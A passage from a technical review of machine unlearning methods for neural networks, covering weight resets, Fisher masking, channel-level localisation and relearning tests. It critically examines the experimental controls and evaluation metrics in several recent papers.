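Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrink weights instead of resetting them. They measure a weight's importance by its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, an average of squared gradients. If a weight's importance to the forgotten data is more than, say, ten times its importance to all the data, they divide the weight by that ratio. A weight of 0.5 with a ratio of 20 becomes 0.025, and a weight with a ratio of 8 stays the same. The ratio is close to the square root of the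 Target Information Score, so it has a similar upper limit. For a client with a fifth of the data, the ratio cannot exceed 5, so a threshold of ten would leave the network unchanged.

In *Unlearning with Fisher Masking*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) subtract each weight's importance on the retained data from its importance on the forgotten data, instead of dividing the two. They set the top 2% of weights to zero (4% on MNIST), then train the whole network further on the retained data. Subtracting keeps a nearly irrelevant weight from scoring as high as an important one, which can happen with the ratio. In the earlier example with five clients, two weights had curvatures of 4 and 0.004 on the forgotten data and none on the retained data, and the ratio gave both a score of 25. Weighted by each group's share of the data, their differences are 0.8 and 0.0008, so the second weight ranks far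 lower.

*DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) is the method closest to the August procedure. It divides each weight's importance to the forgotten data by its importance to the retained data and sets the weight to zero if the ratio is above a threshold. It then freezes the other weights and retrains the zeroed ones, for one epoch on MNIST and three on CIFAR. Shi, Gourgoulias and colleagues (2024) published the method at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision.

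Jung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Reset for Unlearning*, reset whole filters, small groups of weights that respond to local patterns in an image. For each image to be forgotten, they calculate a faint distortion that raises the network's loss. They compare the gradients that the image and the distortion produce in each filter, reinitialise the half of the filters in which the two gradients differ least, and train the network for ten more epochs on the retained data.

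#### Removing a whole class

These methods look best when the task is to forget an entire class. Liu and colleagues averaged 48 runs across four datasets and four types of network. The original networks classified 84.7% of the class to be forgotten correctly, and masking alone reduced this to 1.4%. Masking also lowered accuracy on the other classes from 74.2% to 67.4%, but further training raised it to 76.3%, almost the same as the retrained networks' 76.1%. Further training without masking left accuracy on the forgotten class at 54.1%.

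Foster and colleagues removed the rocket class from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 by changing 1.7% of the weights. The network then classified no rocket images correctly, and its accuracy on the other classes was 74.5%, compared with 72.8% for a network retrained without the rocket images. A membership inference attack identified 93.4% of the forgotten images as training data before unlearning, 2.2% afterwards and 1.0% in the retrained network.

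However, zero accuracy on a class is easy to achieve. Liu and colleagues included a deliberately superficial method that masks only the final-layer weights for the forgotten class. When they trained that network on all the data again, it quickly recovered its original loss on the class. Networks treated with Fisher masking took about as long to recover as a network retrained without the data. The other methods' networks recovered sooner, even though several had also reached zero accuracy.

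The task is harder when a retrained network should still recognise some of the forgotten images. Foster and colleagues removed pictures of the sea from networks that sort images into 20 broad categories. A retrained ResNet18 still classified 91.5% of the sea pictures correctly, because it had learned the category from other scenes, but the unlearned one classified only 75.4% correctly. In a vision transformer, a different type of network, the attack identified 82.2% of the forgotten images after unlearning and 66.0% after retraining. The method therefore removed too much from the ResNet18 and too little from the transformer. Removing too much can also expose the forgotten data, because an attacker may be able to tell from unusual errors which images someone asked to delete.

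#### How further training changes the verdict

Later tests of Golatkar and colleagues' noise method gave very different results depending on whether the model was trained further afterwards. Foster and colleagues used the method on its own to remove rockets from CIFAR-100, and accuracy on the other classes fell to 1.2%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on the remaining classes was 37.9% after the noise and 75.9% after further training, while accuracy on the forgotten class did not recover. This dependence on further training also complicates any comparison between the August and October versions of the reset method.

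With further training, a reset network can even score better than one retrained without the data. Jung and colleagues tested networks that estimate age from photographs of faces. After unlearning 1,500 of about 10,000 training images, their network had a test accuracy of 59.3%, and a membership attack came within 0.6 points of random guessing. The network they retrained from scratch had a test accuracy of only 40.3%, with the attack 6 points away from guessing, and its accuracy did not exceed 55% even after 150 epochs. The unlearned network did better on both measures, but it is clearly not equivalent to the retrained one. Its extra accuracy could come from a better starting point for training or from what it had learned from the forgotten faces, and we can't tell which from the scores. Resetting a random half of the network gave nearly the same result.

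#### Removing random examples

Jung and colleagues object that most masking methods were designed to remove whole classes, whereas a privacy request usually concerns particular people's data. Removing random examples is closer to such a request, but some tests of this kind are too easy to pass. Foster and colleagues tested unlearning on 100 random images from a network's CIFAR-10 training data. A membership inference attack identified 75.8% of them as training data before unlearning and 74.2% after full retraining without them, so even perfect unlearning would hardly have changed the result.

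Shi and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training images from each of two datasets and got very different results. On CIFAR-10, a retrained ResNet18 correctly classified 94.6% of the removed images, about the same as its accuracy on the images it had trained on. The network had memorised little specific to individual images, and DeepClean came within four percentage points of the retrained network.

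On CIFAR-100, the retrained ResNet18 classified every retained image correctly but only 61.0% of the forgotten ones. After DeepClean, the network classified 87.9% of the forgotten images correctly, and the membership attack succeeded on 54.4% of them, compared with 13.8% for the retrained network. If the original network was right about nearly all its training images, DeepClean reduced accuracy on the forgotten images by less than a third as much as retraining did.

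This result is the most direct evidence in these experiments that weights left in place can carry information about the forgotten data. The zeroed weights were retrained only on retained images, so the extra accuracy on the forgotten images must have come mainly from the rest of the network. The retrained network followed a different training schedule, which could account for a few points but hardly for 27. A VGG-16, another image network, finished only 3.9 points above its retrained counterpart, but its accuracy on the retained images was 88.7% instead of 100%, and the attack's success rate on the forgotten images was still 23 points higher.

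## Experiments that change which weights are reset

If the forgotten data left traces in particular weights, resetting those weights should work better than resetting the same number at random. Balordi and colleagues found that choosing weights by score helps when clients hold distinctive data, but that most of the advantage disappears once the reset weights are retrained. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of weights still matters after further training. Wei and colleagues think methods like these usually choose the wrong weights.

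### Scoring against random choice

For the October version, Balordi and colleagues counted how many weights their method reset in each layer, then reset the same number per layer at random in another copy of the network. They did this over a range of removal percentages and plotted relative accuracy against the forgetting score. When each client had an exclusive class or an uneven mixture of classes, the scored reset caused more forgetting for the same loss of test accuracy. When they divided the images at random, the two methods did about equally well.

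They explain the tie by arguing that a random sample of the data resembles the rest, so the network spreads information about it across more weights. But in this split, as noted earlier, the Target Information Score (TIS) probably ranks weights largely by chance. The two methods would then tie even if all the information about the client's data were stored in a few weights that the score could not identify.

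The advantage in the exclusive-class test may come largely from the last layer. Suppose the departing client has all the ship images, and they make up half of its data. For a weight leading into the "ship" output, the curvature on one image is *x*²*q*(1 − *q*), where *x* is the signal passing through the weight and *q* is the network's probability for "ship". If *q* is 0.7 on ships and 0.001 on everything else, *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.21 on ships and 0.001 elsewhere. With signals of similar size, these weights would score about 23, close to the maximum of 25 for one client in five. In the last layer, the scored reset would therefore pick mostly "ship" weights, while only about a tenth of the weights picked by a random reset would be "ship" weights. Resetting them stops the network from answering "ship" and does little harm to other classes, but it doesn't remove what earlier layers learned from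 the ships. Repeating the comparison without resetting the last layer would show how much of the advantage comes from this effect.

The control also tests only the choice of weights within each layer. Under the October rule, the number of resets in a layer depends on how concentrated its scores are, and the random reset uses the same number. If using the scores to set how much of each layer is reset improves the results, the random reset gets the same benefit.

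In an appendix, Balordi and colleagues retrained the reset weights for one epoch after a random reset and after a scored one. The random reset did unexpectedly well, and the scored reset was slightly better only in some cases. They call the retraining "a dominant factor in the unlearning process" and suggest that it hides the initial differences between the two resets. They show this result only for CIFAR-10 with exclusive classes.

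### Resetting whole channels

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues began with two theories of where networks memorise individual examples. Some earlier studies placed memorisation in the deepest layers, which are closest to the output. Maini and colleagues instead found it in small sets of channels scattered through the network. A channel is the group of weights that computes one of a layer's outputs, and it might, for example, detect a particular texture.

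To test these theories, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and chose a tenth of the training images to forget, all from two of the ten classes. They reset different parts of the network, then trained those parts and the final layer on the retained data.

- Resetting only the deepest layers preserved test accuracy, but the network remained much too accurate on the forgotten images unless they reset nearly everything.
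- Resetting the shallowest layers, those closest to the input, removed far more but often lowered test accuracy too much.
- Maini and colleagues' procedure resets one critical channel after another until the network gets a given image wrong. Resetting all the channels that it found for the forgotten images still left the network too accurate on them.

The result for the deepest layers, like the DeepClean result on CIFAR-100, is evidence that influence from the forgotten images remains in the weights that were not reset. Most of the extra accuracy on those images must have come through the earlier layers, which stayed frozen.

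Deletion by Example Localization scores each weight *w* by |*w* · *g*|, where *g* is the gradient of the loss on the forgotten data. This product estimates how much the loss on those data would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.0003. Saliency Unlearning (SalUn) ranks weights by gradient alone, so it would put the weight of 0.001 first.

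The method then scores each channel by the average of its highest-scoring weights and resets whole channels, starting with the highest-scoring, until it reaches a fixed budget. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues expected this to be more reliable than picking single weights, because any estimate of one weight's importance is rough. Like the TIS, the product of weight and gradient is unaffected by rescaling that leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it does not include the weight's importance to the retained data, as the TIS does.

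With a budget of 30% of the weights, accuracy on the forgotten images was within one percentage point of the retrained model's in all five main tests. The tests used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-100 (a larger set of photographs in 100 classes). Test accuracy was 0.8 to 2.2 points below the retrained model's on the two smaller datasets and 5.2 points below on ImageNet-100. When Torkzadehmahani and colleagues cut the budget to 20% on CIFAR-10, their rule lost much less of its effectiveness than SalUn's.

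The claim that the method beats all earlier ones on every unlearning measure is too strong. When it was used to remove randomly chosen house-number images, the membership inference attack result differed from the retrained model's by 4.3 points, whereas ordinary further training on the retained data came within 1.1 points. Elsewhere, the attack's results mostly mirror the accuracy figures, so they add little independent evidence.

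At 30%, the choice of rule had a small effect. In the three tests on SVHN and ImageNet-100, the accuracy of Deletion by Example Localization on the forgotten images differed from the retrained model's by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Resetting single weights by SalUn's rule, followed by the same kind of training, gave a difference of 0.8 to 1.7 points. On ImageNet-100, the gap between the two methods was smaller than the variation between runs.

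### Better forgetting or more damage?

The choice of rule made a much larger difference at a budget of 15%. The table compares eight rules on CIFAR-10, with the forgotten images again taken from two classes. A positive number means the unlearned network was more accurate than the retrained one.

| Weights ranked by | Unit reset | Forgotten images (points) | Test images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
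| Gradient on forgotten data | Channel | +12.3 | −1.6 |
| Weight × gradient on all data | Channel | +2.5 | −3.5 |
| Gradient on forgotten data | Single weight | +7.6 | −3.6 |
| Weight × gradient on forgotten data | Channel | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| Size of weight | Channel | −6.0 | −5.6 |
| Weight × gradient on all data | Single weight | −14.0 | −10.6 |
| Size of weight | Single weight | −15.5 | −10.8 |
| Weight × gradient on forgotten data | Single weight | −15.1 | −11.6 |

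Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that scoring by weight times gradient and resetting whole channels works best, because that combination came closest to the retrained model on the forgotten images. Resetting channels instead of single weights greatly improved the result when the score was weight times gradient, but worsened it when the score was the gradient alone.

The table's rows run from the smallest loss of test accuracy to the largest, and accuracy on the forgotten images falls in almost the same order. Much of the difference between rules could therefore come from how badly the same budget disrupts the network. A rule that appears to forget too little might match the retrained model with a larger budget, and one that forgets too much with a smaller budget. Comparing the rules at equal test accuracy would show whether a rule forgets more because it targets the right weights better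 or because it does more damage to the network.

Using the forgotten data to rank channels mattered less than one might expect. When the gradients came from all the training data instead, the gap on the forgotten images rose from 1.6 points to 2.5. The gap on the membership attack rose more, from 3.3 points to 6.7. When the forgotten images were drawn at random from all ten classes, ranking channels by the size of their weights left a gap of 1.3 points, compared with 0.7 for weight times gradient on the forgotten data. As in Balordi and colleagues' random split, a score based on the forgotten data offered little advantage when those data resembled the rest.

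### A random control after further training

To test whether the choice of weights mattered, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared three selection rules against random resets at a budget of 16%. Each random reset changed as many weights or channels in each layer as the rule it was compared with. They then trained the networks further on the retained data. The figures are again percentage-point differences from the retrained model.

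| Rule | Forgotten images, chosen | Forgotten images, random | Test images, chosen | Test images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels found by Maini and colleagues' procedure | +13.3 | +18.6 | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| Single weights ranked by gradient | +8.3 | +13.3 | −3.5 | −1.9 |
| Channels ranked by weight × gradient | +2.9 | +8.6 | −2.6 | −1.9 |

All three rules brought accuracy on the forgotten images five to six points closer to the retrained model's accuracy than random resets did. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that localised methods succeed "beyond doubt" because they identify the critical weights.

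That overstates the result, because the random resets also left test accuracy 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than resets of the chosen weights did. Among the five rules that reduced test accuracy least in the comparison at 15%, each extra point of lost test accuracy came with roughly four to five points less accuracy on the forgotten images. At that rate, the difference in test accuracy would account for about three to seven points of forgetting, enough to explain most or all of the gap. This estimate is rough, since the same rate may not apply to random resets. A larger random reset that lowered test accuracy as much as the chosen one would have been a better control.

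Other settings may also affect accuracy nearly as much as the choice of weights does. Deletion by Example Localization left accuracy on the forgotten images 1.6 points below the retrained model's at a budget of 15%, but 2.9 points above it at 16%. Resetting slightly more weights should not raise this accuracy by 4.5 points. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each budget, which could explain the change. The gap between chosen and random resets is only a little larger than 4.5 points, but it is more convincing because it appeared for all three rules.

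The random resets also differed greatly from one another. Two of them reset random channels and lost almost the same test accuracy, but one left the network 18.6 points too accurate on the forgotten images and the other only 8.6. These two differed in how many channels they reset in each layer, so changing how the budget was divided among layers made a ten-point difference, about twice the effect of choosing particular weights within layers.

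The October control cannot show whether the TIS divides the resets among the layers well, because the random reset copies its numbers.

### Why the two controls disagree

The most obvious difference between the two studies is that Balordi and colleagues reset single weights, whereas Deletion by Example Localization resets channels. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ranking single weights by gradient also kept its advantage over a random reset after further training.

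The choice of forgotten data is a more likely cause. In the appendix to the October version, the departing client had a class that no other client held. After a reset disrupts the network, it may assign that class some probability on the retained images. The class is wrong for all of those images, so further training lowers its probability regardless of which weights were reset. In Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' test, about half of the images in the two affected classes remained in the retained data, so further training rebuilt the network's knowledge of both classes. Removing the influence of particular images therefore depended more on the reset itself.

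Results from Wei and colleagues are consistent with this. They varied how similar the clients' CIFAR-10 images were and trained the original network further without resetting anything. When the clients had similar mixtures of classes, accuracy on the forgotten data stayed 21.8 points above the retrained network's. The gap was 15.1 points when the mixtures were very uneven, and it disappeared when each client had a single class of its own. The single-class case is weak evidence, though, since even the retrained network correctly classified only 13.9% of test images.

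The two groups also measured success differently. Balordi and colleagues compared curves of forgetting against test accuracy, which show whether the scored reset caused more forgetting for the same loss of accuracy. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared single points, and their random resets had lowered accuracy less. Both findings can therefore be true, because after further training a scored reset might cause more forgetting than a random reset of the same size, but no more than a larger random reset that lowers test accuracy by the same amount.

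The choice of which weights to reset can still matter after further training. In the earlier quadratic example, retraining to convergence erases the effect of the reset weights' starting values, but the result still depends on which weights stay frozen. How much this matters in practice probably depends on how much of the forgotten data's influence remains in the frozen weights.

### The case for resetting redundant weights

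Wei and colleagues divide what a network learns into patterns that the forgotten and retained data share, details found in only one of the two, and information that only the two together provide. They want unlearning to remove only the details specific to the forgotten data. They treat the combined information as negligible because it mainly appears in higher-order terms of an approximation. This assumption is plausible when the forgotten data are a small part of the total, but less so when they are a client's large or unusual dataset.

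Wei and colleagues suggest that these details are concentrated in redundant weights, the ones that matter least for the retained data. Their method, Federated Memorization Pruning (FedMemPrune), therefore resets these weights, which it identifies by their small average gradients across the remaining clients.

They score how strongly each image is memorised by comparing how often the original network labels it correctly with how often three retrained networks do. The score is highest when the original network is right and all three retrained networks are wrong. They report accuracy separately for images with high and low scores.

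Some failures are visible in the separate figures but not in the average. With CIFAR-10 divided at random among ten clients, a rival method called FedAU labelled 89.1% of the forgotten images correctly, close to the retrained model's 90.3%. On the most memorised 5% of those images, however, FedAU labelled 77.9% correctly and the retrained model only 12.8%. FedMemPrune scored 20.3% on this group, and the other five rival methods scored between 36.4% and 73.9%.

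This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which weights are chosen, because the rival methods work in quite different ways. So Wei and colleagues also ran their own procedure with other selection rules, including SalUn's and the channel rule from Deletion by Example Localization.

| Weights reset | Most memorised 5% | Next 5% | Least memorised 80% | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients on forgotten data (SalUn's rule) | 15.2% | 41.3% | 95.2% | 70.3% |
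| The same rule, shallow layers only | 18.8% | 44.0% | 95.6% | 72.9% |
| Redundant weights (FedMemPrune) | 20.9% | 49.7% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| Channels ranked by weight × gradient | 23.6% | 52.0% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| SalUn's rule, deep layers only | 26.8% | 57.3% | 98.8% | 74.7% |
| Retrained model | 12.8% | 34.4% | 99.1% | 74.8% |

The five rules come in the same order in every column, and the better a rule forgot the most memorised images, the more test accuracy it lost. Wei and colleagues describe the results as "relatively similar" but argue that their rule, FedMemPrune, strikes the best balance. In the table, it falls in the middle of this trade-off and is not the closest to the retrained model in any column.

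SalUn's rule came within 2.4 points of the retrained model on the most memorised images, compared with 8.1 for FedMemPrune. This supports resetting weights that are important to the forgotten data, even if they also hold shared patterns. Further training can restore those patterns from the retained data, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. In this experiment it did not restore them fully, since test accuracy remained 4.5 points below the retrained model's.

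However, the targets for the most memorised groups may be too low, because the retrained baseline appears to use the same three networks that sorted the images into groups. If a retrained network has a 30% chance of labelling an image correctly, there is a 34% chance that all three get it wrong. The image then joins the most memorised group and counts as one that retrained networks never get right, even though a fourth retrained network would still have a 30% chance of labelling it correctly. If the baseline used newly retrained networks, the target might rise from 12.8% towards FedMemPrune's 20.9%, and SalUn's rule might appear to forget too much.

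### Small gradients do not mean redundant weights

There is a more basic problem with using gradients to identify redundant weights. At a minimum of the total loss, the forgotten and retained data pull each weight equally hard in opposite directions. If the forgotten data make up a share *p* of the total,

gradient on retained data = −*p*/(1 − *p*) · gradient on forgotten data.

With ten equal clients, every weight's gradient on the retained data is one ninth as large as its gradient on the forgotten data, so the weights with the smallest gradients on the retained data also have the smallest gradients on the forgotten data. FedMemPrune would therefore start by resetting the weights that SalUn's rule would reset last.

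Training stops short of an exact minimum, so the two rankings will not be perfect opposites in practice. But if they are even roughly opposite, the fact that both rules fit the same trade-off between forgetting and test accuracy would suggest that the amount of disruption and the further training mostly determine that trade-off.

A small gradient also doesn't show that a weight is unnecessary for the retained data. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero however steeply the loss rises on either side, so the curvature is a better guide to the weight's importance. Wei and colleagues report a separate experiment in which important weights mainly encoded shared patterns, while redundant ones were more closely tied to memorisation. To establish that these weights are redundant, they would need to measure how much performance on the retained data falls without them.

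### Does the TIS already spare shared patterns?

The TIS addresses part of Wei and colleagues' objection because it gives a low score to weights that matter as much to the retained data as to the forgotten data. The curvatures on the two sets of data can still be meaningfully compared at a minimum because, unlike the gradients, they do not cancel there.

The TIS still differs from a test of redundancy. A weight with a curvature of 40 on the forgotten data and 5 on the retained data scores about 11, high enough that it would probably be reset, even though it clearly matters for the retained data. A weight with no curvature on the forgotten data and almost none on the retained data scores zero, but a rule based on redundancy would reset it. The two approaches give the same result for weights that matter only for the forgotten data.

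They also share a weakness when one weight carries both a shared pattern and a memorised detail, because sparing the weight to keep the pattern also keeps the detail. If memorised details mostly sit in weights that the retained data hardly use, as Wei and colleagues believe, the TIS leaves little influence behind when it spares the weights that the retained data use heavily. If the details are mixed into shared weights, a score that better protects accuracy on the retained data also leaves more influence behind.

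Deletion by Example Localization avoids this compromise by resetting important channels whether or not the retained data use them, then retraining the network to repair the damage. An operator who can't retrain the network can't do this. If retraining is possible, a useful experiment would compare resetting weights chosen by the TIS, by weight times gradient, by redundancy and at random, with the same further training and at equal test accuracy. It should also vary how the resets are divided among the layers, since that made the largest difference in the random controls.

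## Tests for traces that accuracy does not show

A network can fail on the forgotten data and still hold much of what it learned from them, as in the earlier example with two weights. To find such traces, researchers train an unlearned network a little further and measure how quickly it relearns the forgotten data. They also compare its internal signals with those of other networks, and check how performance changes along paths between two sets of weights. Balordi and colleagues measured only outputs, so we can only use results on other methods to infer how theirs would do on these tests.

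### Why a network can pass output tests

An image network's last layer turns the signals from earlier layers into one score per class. Subtracting 100 from every "ship" score would stop the network from ever answering "ship", so its accuracy on ships would be zero. A membership attack that uses the probability of the right answer would get a value near zero for every ship, whether or not the network had trained on it. Yet only one number in the network would have changed, and the earlier layers would still separate ships from everything else.

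In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) measured how much of this separation survives unlearning. They made a ResNet18 unlearn one class of CIFAR-10 or ten classes of CIFAR-100, then used five images per class to test how well its internal signals could still identify the forgotten classes. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, with five images | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, with five images |
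|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 58.7% | 0% | 44.6% |
| SalUn | 0% | 95.3% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Fisher | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0% | 96.7% |

The retrained network is the control. It never saw the forgotten class, but the signals it learned from other classes were enough to identify 58.7% of the CIFAR-10 images. A network could therefore reach 50% on this test without any hidden knowledge. SalUn scored 95.3%, about 37 points higher than the control, which is hard to explain unless the network's signals still reflect its training on the class. Like resetting by score, SalUn changes only selected weights.

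On CIFAR-100, SalUn's network recovered much less than the control, but its accuracy on the retained training images had also fallen to 22.9%. Poor recovery can therefore be a sign of general damage, which is a particular concern for resets that aren't followed by further training.

Ha and colleagues treat lower recovery as better. Their method scatters the network's signals for the forgotten class and reduces recovery on CIFAR-10 to 0.2%. Such low recovery may help against someone trying to restore the class, but it is 58 points below the control and even further from the retrained network's result than SalUn's is.

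### Opposite answers for digits and faces

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, ran a relearning test on networks that generate images. They trained one to forget the digit 1 from MNIST and another to forget male faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their method, also called UNO, trains on the retained data while pushing the gradients of the retained and forgotten data towards a right angle with each other.

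They then trained each unlearned network for 50 steps on 20 forgotten examples and measured the rise in the share of its generated images that a classifier assigned to the forgotten class. The score is this rise divided by the rise for a control network previously trained only on retained data, so a score of 1 means both learn the class equally fast. UNO scored 0.27 on MNIST and 1.36 on CelebA, so the unlearned network learned the class more slowly than the control on MNIST and faster on CelebA.

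Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the method removed the digit but left information about the faces in the network. Their conclusion about the digit is too strong, because a network equivalent to the control would score about 1. A score of 0.27 means that something slows relearning, but the cause could be the absence of the data's influence or some other change to the weights. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forgotten data, scored 0 on MNIST, but its network could no longer generate recognisable digits.

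The CelebA result is also uncertain because it comes from one run with 128 generated images per measurement. If the control's share had risen from 0% to 20%, for example, a score of 1.36 would mean a rise to about 27%, and a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. The three other methods tested on CelebA also scored above 1, but they share the same control, so an unusually low result for it would have raised every score.

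A membership attack on the forgotten faces provides no evidence that UNO removed their traces, because the attack couldn't detect them even in the original network, which had trained on them. For a randomly chosen pair of a forgotten face and a new face, the original network had a lower loss on the forgotten face 50.2% of the time. The figure for UNO's network was 50.3%, and both are close to the 50% expected by chance.

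MNIST is the dataset on which the August version of resetting by score came closest to retraining. The contrast between datasets is a reason not to rely on those good results, because results might differ for photographs.

### Recovery without the forgotten data

A relearning test that uses the forgotten data partly measures how easy those data are to learn. Training on retained data alone avoids most of this problem. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared both kinds of training on language models that had learned facts about fictitious authors. They measured "extraction strength", the largest share of an answer that a model can complete word for word when given the words before it. A model that needs the first 90 of 100 words has an extraction strength of 0.1.

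The table shows results for a Llama model with a billion weights, averaged over three amounts of forgotten data. Each kind of further training lasted one epoch. RMU pushes the model's internal signals towards random targets, and NPO trains the model to avoid its former answers. Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), the paper's method, sets selected weights to zero.

| Model | Before | After retained data | After forgotten data | After both |
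|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on retained data | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| FRP | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |

Training for an epoch on the retained data did not increase the control's extraction strength, but it more than tripled the gradient-ascent model's. That model cannot have learned the missing answers from the retained data, or the control would have learned them too. Gradient ascent had also damaged the model's general ability to answer questions, and repairing that ability probably made surviving knowledge usable again. Training on the retained data restored more than training on the forgotten data did, perhaps because the retained set is much larger and an epoch takes more steps.

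After a reset, the operator may train the model for an epoch on the retained data, and clients in a federated system may continue training it for months. The operator should therefore check performance on the forgotten data again after this training, and compare it with that of a retrained model given the same extra training steps.

### Distance moved and weights chosen

*From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), by Siddiqui and colleagues, had linked resistance to relearning with how far unlearning moves a model's weights. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of weights matters more. They define each weight's importance to the forgotten data as its size multiplied by the ratio of its input's activity on the forgotten data to its activity on the retained data. Inverting the ratio gives its importance to the retained data. Their Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) is

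cos(importance to forgotten data, squared changes) − cos(importance to retained data, squared changes),

where each cosine runs over all the weights and measures how closely two patterns match.

Suppose two weights both have size 1. The first weight's input is four times as active on the forgotten data as on the retained data, and the second's is four times as active on the retained data as on the forgotten data. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of about 0.94. Changing both by the same amount gives 0, however large the change is.

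Across 30 unlearned models, the amount relearned had a rank correlation of −0.36 with distance and −0.78 with FRAG. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher values always relearned less. Without the models made by FRP, which follows the same principle as FRAG, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for FRAG.

FRAG is probably less useful for comparing methods that change nearly every weight. On the smaller Llama model, ranking four such methods by their average FRAG scores puts them in exactly the wrong order. NPO had the lowest score and relearned the least, while RMU had the highest and relearned the most. The reported correlations come from individual models with different amounts of forgotten data, so they needn't match these averages, but the mismatch is large. The evidence better supports using FRAG to distinguish selective changes from widespread ones, which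 Chen and colleagues also describe as its main strength.

Selective changes might last through further training on the retained data. In an ordinary layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If that input is zero on all the retained data, training on those data cannot move the weight, so a zeroed weight stays at zero. The Target Information Score (TIS) also tends to favour such weights, because a zero input makes the weight's curvature on the retained data zero. A reset to the initial value should therefore last too. However, the weights that were not reset can still carry the forgotten data's influence.

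FRP is the closest of these methods to a reset, and its results for different shares of zeroed weights illustrate this limit. The shares below apply to the feed-forward layers of the smaller Llama model in the test of forgetting 10% of the data. Utility combines measures of performance on other questions.

| Weights zeroed | Extraction strength | After an epoch on retained data | Utility before that epoch |
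|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.163 | 0.219 | 0.544 |
| 1% | 0.107 | 0.147 | 0.520 |
| 3% | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.408 |
| 10% | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.143 |
| Retrained model | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.593 |

Zeroing 3% of the weights matches the retrained model almost exactly at first, but further training raises extraction strength to 0.100. Zeroing 10% leaves extraction strength near the retrained model's after the same training, but utility is only about a quarter of the retrained model's. Balordi and colleagues choose the removal percentage by comparing outputs with a retrained model's, so the percentage they choose could also match immediately after the reset but not after further training.

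FRP's ranking also includes the size of each weight, so that pruning changes the model meaningfully. The TIS has no equivalent safeguard against resetting weights that hardly affect the loss.

### Blending every weight with random values

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, change all the weights a little at a time. At each step, their method replaces a weight *w* with

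α*w* + (1 − α)*r*,

where *r* is a new random value, and also takes an ordinary training step on the retained data. With α = 0.9999, which they used for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 10,000 blends would leave about 37% of a weight's original value if training didn't rebuild it. No weight simply keeps its trained value, as more than 90% typically do after an October reset.

Blending mainly shrinks the weights towards zero, contrary to the paper's claim that enough of it makes them resemble newly initialised ones. The random values are independent, so they largely cancel out, and at α = 0.9999 their combined spread levels off at about 0.7% of the spread of ordinary initial values. The method may still work, but not because it returns the network to its untrained state.

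To measure relearning, Tran and Woo train a network on the forgotten images for 100 epochs and add up the share of those images it gets wrong at each epoch. In one comparison, the total was 44.9 for a retrained network, 30.8 for one that had trained on random labels for the forgotten images, and 4.3 for one that had only trained further on the retained data. These totals correspond to average error rates of about 45%, 31% and 4%.

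This total depends on the starting accuracy as well as the speed of relearning. A network that still classifies most forgotten images correctly will have a low total even if it improves slowly. Comparing networks that start with the same accuracy would be a better way to find traces that accuracy does not show.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, blending gave results fairly close to retraining. In a test of removing the influence of half of a ResNet50's training images, the model classified 48.3% of those images correctly after blending, 42.9% after retraining and 59.5% after further training alone. Blending also increased the relearning total in the classification experiments. But when the researchers used it to remove a concept from the image generator Stable Diffusion, the total fell slightly, from 538 to 524 with one unlearning method and from 530 to 525 with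 another.

They attribute the reversal to Adam, the optimiser they used for relearning in that experiment. This is plausible, because their theory relies on differences in curvature to slow ordinary gradient descent, and Adam reduces that slowing by adjusting each weight's step size separately. A relearning test should therefore use more than one optimiser.

Further training on retained data looks much better in *SoK*. In that review's CIFAR-10 experiment, which allowed only small changes to the weights during recovery, it was the only approximate method that stayed close to the retrained baseline. But unlike Tran and Woo's networks, which had learned from ordinary images, the original network in this experiment had trained on images altered to prevent it from learning the class properly, so there was less to unlearn.

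The operator could combine resetting by score with blending by resetting the highest-scoring weights, then gradually blending the others while training on retained data. These results do not show whether that would remove more influence than blending alone.

### Internal signals in language models

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal signals of language models before unlearning, after it, and after relearning. One of its measures, centred kernel alignment, is close to 1 when two models arrange the same examples in nearly the same way relative to one another. After a single deletion request, it stayed close to 1 throughout Yi-6B, a six-billion-weight model. With one version of gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 66.2%, then returned to about 77% after one pass of relearning on that text.

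High similarity to the original model is not enough to show that the forgotten text still has influence. That text was a tiny part of the training data, so a model retrained without it might have almost the same internal signals. The researchers compare relearned models with the original but not with a retrained control, so it is also unclear how much of the recovered accuracy was new learning.

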